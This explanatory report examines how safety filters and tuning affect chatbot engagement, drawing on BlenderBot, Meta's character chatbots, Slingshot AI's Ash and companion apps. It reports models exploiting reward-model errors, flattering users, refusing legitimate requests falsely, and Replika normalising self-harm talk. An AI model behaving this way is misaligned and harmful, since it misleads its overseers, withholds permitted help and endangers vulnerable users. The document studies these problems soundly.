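| Filter: older safety data and sensitive topics | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Filter: Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
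| Trained to change the subject | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Trained to give a canned reply | Not rated | 40% | Not reported |

Only the 37% and 40% results differ significantly from an even split. If the results are taken at face value, most of the filters made BlenderBot much safer with little or no loss of engagement, and the researchers conclude that a chatbot can be both safe and engaging.

But the test was unlikely to detect a loss in engagingness. With the classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, BlenderBot changed the subject so rarely that raters were mostly comparing it with itself. The test was also small enough to miss a moderate loss. A 60–40 split counted as significant and a 55–45 split did not, which suggests between 100 and 380 judgments per comparison and a margin of error of 5 to 10 percentage points.

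The sensitive-topic filter changed the subject far more often and clearly lost the engagement comparison, perhaps because it avoided subjects people want to talk about. But when Xu and colleagues combined it with a safety classifier, the chatbot changed the subject just as often and raters had no preference. The researchers could not explain the difference, and chance may account for part of it.

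Nobody rated a filter that used canned replies, so the evidence against them is indirect and comes from the version trained to give one. In an automated test on friendly chat, that version gave its canned reply 1.2% of the time, while the version trained to change the subject did so 0.2% of the time. Raters may have disliked how often the first version gave its canned reply, as well as the reply itself.

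The safety score of the best filters may be too high. The 180 conversations came from six versions of the chatbot, none of which used the classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, so the people in them had no chance to learn how to get past it. While the researchers were collecting the data, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message, apparently because workers were learning the weaknesses of the chatbot they were talking to.

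A bigger problem is that raters judged safety in hostile chats and engagingness in friendly ones. Neither test focuses on sincere messages from unhappy users.

### Meta's live tests

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie and colleagues describe how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its character chatbots between early 2024 and spring 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. Meta tested each of the other eight for seven days, typically by giving the new version to 10% of users and comparing them with another 10% who had the current version.

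Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active, counting everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all during the week.

The table shows how each version changed engagement compared with the one it replaced. A win rate is the share of test prompts on which Meta's reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's.

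| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | False refusals, users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% | |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% | 48.8% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% | 30.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% | 28.5% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% | 26.5% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% | 19.3% |
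| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% | 14.9% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 20.4% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures, but their detailed results show only six, because breadth fell slightly with version 8, though by less than the margin of error. Versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved significantly on both.

Depth can rise because less active users leave. Suppose five users send 10 messages each in a week and another five send 50 each, so depth is 30 messages per user. If a new version drives away the five lighter users, depth rises to 50, although the total falls from 300 messages to 250. Breadth would also fall, which is a good reason to report both depth and breadth.

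Version 12 is the most instructive because it failed despite having the highest win rate on users' prompts, 70.7%. Engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying that training had pushed the model toward replies that the reward model scored unreliably. Reward models from that period agreed with annotators on only about 63% to 65% of choices between replies in live chats, so they made many errors that training could exploit.

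Meta's team now tries to keep win rates below 65%. The table offers little support for that limit, since versions 11 and 14 exceeded it and were among the most successful. A large gap between the two win rates seems to be a better warning sign, though the evidence is a single failure. The gap was 27 points for version 12, which failed, and no more than 11 for any other version.

Meta also decided to use predictions of what users would do, such as give a thumbs-up, only to help choose training examples, not to train the model directly. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictions favored flattery.

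### What Meta's results say about filtering

Nie and colleagues do not report the threshold of Meta's live safety filter or how many prompts and replies it rejects, and they describe no test in which only the filter changed. Both groups in each A/B test presumably had the same filter. If a new version of the chatbot wrote more unsafe replies, the filter would block more of them, and the test might show lower engagement but no sign of a safety problem.

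The false refusals in the table come from the model, so they don't show how often the filter blocks a good reply. The report is also inconsistent about how far they fell. According to its text, the rate on users' prompts fell from over 20% to under 5%, but the table's figures, which come from its appendix, never go below 14.9%. The appendix is probably right, because its figures for internal prompts match the 25.5% relative improvement given in the text. Either way, a language model judged replies to selected test prompts, so users may have met refusals less often than these rates suggest.

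Fewer refusals may have contributed to the rise in engagement, but engagement did not always rise when refusals fell. In version 12, refusals fell a little and depth also fell, while in version 15 both rose. Meta was also making other changes, including adding image generation in version 9, which raised breadth by 1.7%.

Engagement might also have risen because the chatbots became more flattering. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and none of the metrics that Nie and colleagues list distinguishes warmth from flattery.

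### Rejecting a whole version

An operator can apply the filter-then-rank rule to whole versions of a chatbot by discarding any that are less safe and then choosing the most engaging of the rest. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe doing this with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. They changed only its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation.

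In each of eight cycles, AI agents looked for problems in recent conversations and wrote new prompts. Clinicians reviewed these, and up to three went into an A/B test against the current prompt for about 48 hours. Software checked the chatbot's messages for flattery and for safety violations, such as mishandled suicide safety planning. A prompt that made either problem worse was ruled out, even if it improved next-day retention, the share of users who come back the following day. The remaining prompt with the largest retention gain became the new standard.

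This rule excluded a prompt called "Conversational brevity" in the fourth cycle. The software found flattery in 13.78% of the prompt's messages, compared with 2.72% for the current prompt. Its rate of safety violations was slightly lower than the current prompt's, so a safety check alone would have passed it, as OpenAI's checks passed the flattering GPT-4o update. Zhu and colleagues call the excluded prompt's effect on retention acceptable but give no figure, so readers can't tell how much the rule reduced engagement.

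A chatbot can flatter users less without losing engagement. The winning prompt in the fifth cycle, which the team labeled "Honest over agreeable," raised next-day retention by 5.1%. This was one of only two gains that were significant on their own.

That 5.1% is probably too high, because the prompt that wins a noisy test has usually also been lucky. The researchers corrected for this by pulling each result toward the average:

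adjusted gain = μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here y is the measured gain, s is its standard error, μ is the average true gain of all the prompts tested (1.02%), and τ is how much the true gains vary (1.88%). The winner of the first cycle had a measured gain of 5.91% with a standard error of 5.00%, so b is only 0.12 and the adjusted gain is 1.6%. For the fifth cycle, the adjusted gain is 2.6%.

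Over all eight cycles, the correction reduces the total gain in next-day retention from 29.4% to 13.2% (95% interval: 4.4% to 22.7%). An operator that tried several filter thresholds and kept the most engaging one would need a similar correction.

The safety check could miss an increase in violations because they are so rare. With the current prompt in the fourth cycle, 0.018% of messages contained a violation, or about two in 10,000, so a prompt that doubled the rate could easily pass by luck. The team also couldn't measure the long-term effect directly, because it kept no group of users on the original prompt. Company policy forbids leaving people on a version it believes is worse.

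Retention can rise while users become less open. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations that began like real ones, generated several candidate replies, and chose the one with the best predicted effect on the user. Choosing replies only for how likely the user was to agree achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention that came from using all 26 signals. But these replies drew shorter messages with fewer signs of distress, which the researchers attribute to users confiding less. A harm measure based on what users write would have counted the drop in signs of distress as an improvement.

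### How companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users

A chatbot can serve a vulnerable user badly even when a filter would accept every reply. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure in about 47,000 messages from real conversations. Users of Character.AI and Replika donated 145 of the transcripts. The other 386 came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to GPT-4.1, which remembered their earlier sessions.

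Google's Gemini labeled each user message by the kind of vulnerability it showed, if any, and each reply by type, such as advice, sympathy or a follow-up question. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's apparent objective from its behavior, to estimate how likely each platform was to give each type of reply to each kind of message. On conversations held back for testing, the estimates were about as accurate overall as simple counts, so they can be read as response rates.

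When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer practical help, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no typical response, perhaps because the transcripts mixed many user-created characters.

GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its chance of responding to inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, while its chance of setting a boundary, referring the user to outside help or pushing back rose by about 4. Hardly any of that rise was pushback. Meta's seven-day tests and Slingshot AI's 48-hour tests would have ended before most of this change.

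Chu and colleagues measured responses but did not measure their effects. A referral may be the best reply to someone in danger, and a follow-up question can be intrusive. Their transcripts also can't show what a filter did, because they record only the reply the user received, which may reflect the model, its instructions and any safety layer together.

The comparison between platforms is weaker than the result over time. People chose which conversations to donate, and the Replika data comes from only 47 conversations, a few of them extremely long. Gemini also missed about two-thirds of the replies that human annotators classed as boundaries, pushback or referrals, so the true rates are probably higher.

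### What each kind of test misses

| Method | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Errors on a known set of messages | Problems that develop over a conversation |
| Paid raters | Which of two conversations a stranger prefers | Whether the user would come back |
| Adversarial testers | What gets through when people attack the chatbot | Good replies that sincere users lose |
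| Short live tests | Immediate changes in use | Gradual effects and rare harms |
| Measures of active users | How much the remaining users do | Everyone who has left |

The choice of fixed test prompts can hide the effect of a filter's threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested one filter at many thresholds. Loosening the filter made little difference to how often the system answered harmful prompts from AdvBench, a common test set, but substantially increased answers to the harmful prompts in XSTest, which were harder for the filter to recognize. An operator that used only AdvBench might conclude that the threshold barely matters. Stricter settings also caused more refusals of legitimate requests, but tests on fixed prompts don't measure whether such refusals annoy users or make them stop using the app.

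Simulated users can hold whole conversations, including ones too dangerous to try with real people. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used artificial personas to hold 1,674 conversations with Replika, which frequently mirrored or normalized talk of self-harm, food restriction and violent fantasies.

Whether simulated users can predict engagement is less certain. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues compared their retention forecasts with the results of 16 live experiments. When the forecast and the experiment both showed a significant change, they agreed on its direction 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to screen out bad ideas, but the researchers still confirm the results with real users.

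### A test that would isolate the filter

An operator with enough users could measure the filter's effect directly.

| Step | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Randomly assign each user to a stricter or looser threshold | Makes the groups comparable |
| Keep the generator, the ranker and the replacement replies the same | Leaves the filter as the only difference |
| Log every candidate with its score, including rejected ones | Shows exactly where the filter made a difference |
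| Have people label a sample of candidates | Separates correct rejections from false positives |
| Track harm and return visits for months | Catches slow effects |

The operator should assign filter thresholds to users, not to individual messages, because rejecting one reply can affect the rest of a conversation, and whether someone returns the next month can only be measured per user. If the model needs an update during the test, both groups should get it at the same time.

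The looser setting must not expose anyone to serious harm. The operator could keep the self-harm threshold fixed and vary only the thresholds for milder categories, such as swearing or controversial topics. It could also compare the current filter with a stricter one, which would still show how additional false positives affect engagement.

The log matters because most users will never notice the difference between the two filters. Suppose a higher score means a more harmful reply, and one group's filter removes replies that score above 0.5 while the other's removes those above 0.7. Only replies that score between 0.5 and 0.7 are treated differently. The chatbot behaves identically in both groups until the ranker would first pick such a reply, so the operator can restrict the comparison to users who reach that point without undoing the randomization.

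A test can need far fewer users if it compares only those for whom the stricter filter would change a reply. Suppose 4% of users are affected in this way, and the stricter filter cuts their chance of still being active three months later from 10% to 5%. Among all users, the rate falls only from 10% to 9.8%. Detecting that drop with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 350,000 users in each group. Comparing only the affected users would take about 430 of them in each group, which means enrolling about 11,000 users per group.

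People then have to label some of the logged replies, without seeing their scores or whether the filter rejected them. Sampling more heavily near the threshold is better than taking a simple random sample of accepted replies, which would contain very few unsafe ones. In the earlier example, the filter passed 9,415 replies, only 10 of them unsafe, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. The labels then have to be weighted to correct for the uneven sampling. If the operator samples half of the replies just below the threshold and one in 100 of the rest, each unsafe reply from near the threshold counts as two and each one from elsewhere counts as 100.

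These labels are also the only practical measure of the most serious harms. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm during the test, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 235,000 users in each group. An operator that suspected a doubling should stop the test long before it reached that many users. Surveys could cover more common problems, such as loneliness or dependence on the chatbot.

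The operator also has to keep counting users who quit. Suppose each group has 1,000 users, 100 of them distressed, and the stricter filter frustrates 60 of the distressed users into quitting. A survey of active users would find distress in 4.3% of the strict group and 10% of the other, so the filter would appear to reduce distress even though it had helped no one.

For return visits, the solution is to divide by the number of users assigned to each group. *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal health chatbot, reports messages per assigned user over periods of 7 to 30 days in a randomized trial.

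Harm is harder to track because people who leave also tend not to answer surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached only 439 of them about a year later, 108 of whom had stopped using chatbots. It kept those 108 in the analysis with their use set to zero and applied a statistical correction for the people who never replied. An operator could do the same and pay former users to respond, since the chatbot's logs don't show which of them found help elsewhere and which gave up looking for it.
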